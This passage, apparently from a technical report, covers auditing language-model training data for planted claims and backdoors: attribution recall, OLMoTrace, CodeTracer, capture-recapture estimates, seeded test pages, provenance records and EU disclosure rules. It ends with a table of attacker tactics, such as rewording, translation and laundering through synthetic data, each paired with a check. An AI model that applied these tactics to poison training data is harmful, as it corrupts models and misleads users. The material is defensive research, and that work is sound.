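Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how redundancy affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, each stated in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents, and tested what share of these documents various methods could find (their recall). When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the recall of TRAK, a leading method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of EK-FAC, another method, fell from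 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero.

Part of the problem is in the arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the usual loss is

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L′

where L′ is an alternative loss, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Once the model is 99% sure of a token, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the alternative one. A well-learned claim thus leaves almost no gradient at the very words that state it. Most methods then average over the whole document, which buries those words under the rest.

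Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading distractors, these changes raised the recall of the simplest method from 0.01 to 1.00. This suggests that redundancy hides documents from particular formulas more than from attribution in general. But the facts came from fine-tuning on a small dataset, and nobody has shown the same improvement for copies scattered through pretraining. BM25 did well throughout because each fact contained a distinctive name, and it would probably do well on Varnholt for the same reason.

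The form of the question may also affect the result. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five tests in seven answer formats. Examples with the same format had similar gradients even across different tests, with an adjusted similarity near 0.4. Examples from the same test in different types of format had an adjusted similarity near zero. They studied fine-tuning examples, where formats such as multiple choice are very distinct, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary prose. An auditor would still be wise to trace the Varnholt claim from several kinds of prompt, including an unfinished encyclopedia entry and a forum reply.

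### Tracing by matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public tracing system, which matches text instead of using gradients. The system compares an Olmo model's answer with all of the model's training data, some 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds runs of words that appear in both, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows the matching documents. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

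OLMoTrace is built to explain an answer, not to list every copy. It shows at most ten documents for each run of words, chosen at random if there are more, and it finds only exact matches. Its developers warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. Small changes to a text can make it less accurate. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Rewording would break up matches in prose in much the same way.

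Poison forensics starts from known bad behaviour. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, which takes a malicious suggestion from a code-writing model and looks for the fine-tuning examples responsible. CodeTracer relies on the suggestion keeping some of the meaning and structure of the poisoned examples. The same method could work for a backdoor whose documents spell out the bad behaviour, but only after someone has observed that behaviour.

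Tracing is probably most useful for finding the first few planted pages. The auditor can then look up who owns those sites, what else they published and which unusual details the pages share, and use this to search for the rest.

### Estimating what the searches missed

Once an auditor has run two different searches, the method that ecologists use to count fish gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first search finds 400 copies of a claim, the second finds 300, and 240 copies are in both. Then

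total ≈ (first × second) / shared = (400 × 300) / 240 = 500

The two searches found 460 different copies between them, so they missed about 40.

Chance alone could make this estimate wrong by about 18 in either direction, so the number missed could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 60. If 50 pages are enough to teach the model the claim, the auditor cannot yet tell whether deleting the 460 would work.

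A shared blind spot distorts the estimate more, even if it is only partial. Suppose that, besides those 500 copies, the attacker planted 300 in a disguised style, and each search finds only one in ten of them. The searches now find 430 and 330 copies, and about 243 of them turn up in both. The formula estimates a total of 584 copies. The two searches together have found 517, so the auditor believes 67 remain. In fact there are 800 copies, and 283 remain.

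The best protection is to use searches that fail for different reasons. A search for wording and a search for meaning will both struggle with a page that never names the glue, but a search based on who owns the sites doesn't depend on the text. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one search covers mostly English pages and the other mostly German ones, so that they overlap very little. A third search helps to reveal such patterns, although no number of searches can count pages that none of them could find. The auditor also has to check the results for wrong matches before calculating the estimate, because these seldom turn up in both searches and so inflate the total.

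### Seeded test documents

A more direct way to measure recall is to plant harmless test documents and see how many the search finds. One team writes pages about an invented subject and adds them to a copy of the raw crawl. A second team, which has not seen the pages, gets one as a lead and looks for the others. The first team has the full list, so it can calculate recall exactly and keep the test pages out of the training data.

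The number of test pages limits how high a recall the test can show. If the searchers find all s pages, they can be 95% confident that their recall is above about 1 − 3/s. It therefore takes about 150 pages to show a recall of 98% and about 3,000 to show 99.9%. These figures assume that the searchers find or miss each page independently. Pages from one test campaign tend to share a style and a set of sites, so 3,000 of them prove much less than they would if the results were independent. Thirty small campaigns by different writers would be a better test than a single large campaign.

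Seeds measure recall only for text that resembles them. If their writers don't try to hide them, the result will overstate how well the search finds hidden text, as would the 98% recall of the biology keyword list, which nobody had tried to evade. The writers should know how the search works and try to beat it.

Marked documents can also show whether a model trained on a given text. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hid sequences of invisible characters in documents, then prompted fine-tuned models with the first part of a sequence to see whether they produced the rest. To rule out chance, they compared the results with those for sequences they had never used. The test detected 96.7% of the marked collections with no false positives, and the marks survived six standard data-cleaning pipelines.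 A developer could use such marks to follow test pages through its own pipeline. They would be poorly suited to measuring recall, though, because a search could find the pages by their odd characters. Li and colleagues did not design the marks to withstand deliberate removal by a developer.

### Honest text that looks coordinated

Many honest texts share a single source. Hundreds of newspapers print the same agency report within an hour, and many of them reword it. Translators put one article into twenty languages. Countless sites take their facts from Wikipedia, including its mistakes. When an agency gets a name wrong, every newspaper that uses the report repeats the error. Copy detection can show that these newspapers share a source, but not whether anyone meant to deceive.

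Popular mistakes cause a different kind of false alarm. The formula for shared errors assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but many people independently believe that New York City is the capital of New York State. Dong and colleagues offer a version that allows for common errors, but using it requires knowing or estimating how common each error is.

Even shared wording can have an innocent explanation. Jha and colleagues found that seven-word matches in one training corpus covered about 20% of "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd that quotes a poem from 1910 and came out after the corpus was complete. An auditor who looked only at the overlap, and not at the dates, might have concluded that the corpus contained copies of the song.

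Because planted claims are rare, even an accurate check would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a million claims in a corpus each appear on at least 40 sites, and ten of those claims are planted. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. People would have to review the flagged claims, or the developer would need a response that does little harm when a flag is wrong.

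One such response is to limit how many pages a single origin can contribute on any one claim. If the limit were ten, the Varnholt hoax would shrink from 300 pages to 10 without anyone having to decide it was false. An agency report would stay in the corpus too, though the model might learn it less well. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would depend on how accurately the auditor could estimate which pages share an origin.

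### Records that the audit depends on

Much of this evidence disappears unless the developer saves it when collecting the data. The most useful records are:

- **Raw snapshots.** The original page contains links, account codes and other traces that the extracted text does not. A live page may have changed or vanished by the time anyone investigates.
- **Crawl dates.** The date on which a crawler first saw a page shows that it existed by then, whatever date the page displays.
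- **Filter decisions.** The developer should be able to tell which rule removed a document and which version of the rule was in use. The addresses of discarded duplicates matter too. When MinHash removes 39 near-copies and keeps one, the 39 addresses are what shows that 40 sites published the text.
- **Use in training.** The number of times the model saw each document, and when, affects how much the document could have taught it.
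- **Synthetic-data lineage.** For every machine-written text, the developer needs to know which documents went into it and which model produced it.

A deletion can fail if the developer has no record of which texts were derived from which sources. Suppose the developer's rewriting program turned each of the 300 Varnholt pages into four new texts. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of planted claims kept their meaning through such rewriting, so about 800 of the 1,200 new texts would still credit her with the glue. These texts have no web address of their own. A developer who deleted all 300 original pages without a record of their derivatives would leave more copies in the corpus than the attacker planted.

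Keeping records can conflict with privacy law, since a full snapshot of a page may contain personal data that someone has asked the developer to erase. The developer could delete the text and keep the page's address, dates and numerical fingerprint. That would preserve some evidence of the page's origin, but not enough to run a new search by meaning.

### What disclosure rules and standards require

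The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, companies must name the largest public datasets they used, describe their crawlers and say when they collected data. They must also name models they used to generate synthetic data and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

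This is enough to reveal some large sources. The English-language Pravda site, with about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, would probably appear on the list if its pages passed a developer's filters, but forty small sites with seven or eight pages each probably would not. The summary also omits the dates of individual pages, the documents the filters removed, and the owners of the domains. It is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and was not designed for finding poisoned data.

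The Act also requires most of these companies to keep technical documentation for regulators, covering where the data came from, how they selected it and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. This documentation can be more detailed than the public summary, but the Act does not require a history of each document in the data.

Provenance standards offer ways to record such a history. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, can express that one text derives from another and who was responsible. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, describes machine-learning datasets in a form that software can read. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe and Microsoft among others, attaches to a file a signed record of its origin and edits. A developer could use PROV and Croissant to record the lineage of its synthetic text.

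All three depend on someone supplying honest information. An attacker can leave pages unsigned, like nearly all text on the web, or sign them under 40 different names. A valid signature would show only that the holder of a certain key signed the page, so the auditor would still have to work out whether the 40 signers are independent.

### Attacker behaviours and the checks that would find them

Most of these checks are untested on a pretraining corpus, and several work only if the developer kept the right records.

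| What the attacker does | Evidence it leaves | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords one claim many times | The same claim and rare details, with little shared wording | Group pages by claim, then look for details that appear nowhere else |
| Repeats several false statements across sites | Shared errors | Compare pairs of sites for copying |
| Puts one lie in otherwise accurate pages | No trace of the claim before the first planted page | Search older crawls and scanned books |
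| Publishes many pages at once | A burst of new pages on an obscure subject | Compare the dates on which crawlers first saw them |
| Runs many sites | Shared owners, hosts, certificates or advertising accounts | Compare raw page code and registration records |
| Posts on other people's sites | The same claim in comments on unrelated pages | Group passages and accounts instead of whole sites |
| Makes the sites cite each other | Citations that lead in a circle | Follow each citation back to its origin |
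| Generates the pages with a language model | Similar structure and phrasing | Compare style within a group of pages about one claim |
| Translates the pages | The same claim and errors in several languages | Extract claims into one language before grouping |
| Gets the claim into synthetic data | Machine-written texts with planted pages among their sources | Follow the lineage records from each planted page |
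| Plants a backdoor | A bad output that resembles the poisoned examples | Trace the output to its examples, then search for the trigger they share |
| Writes pages to evade a known search | Low recall on test pages written the same way | Seed the corpus with disguised pages, then add a search that uses a different signal |
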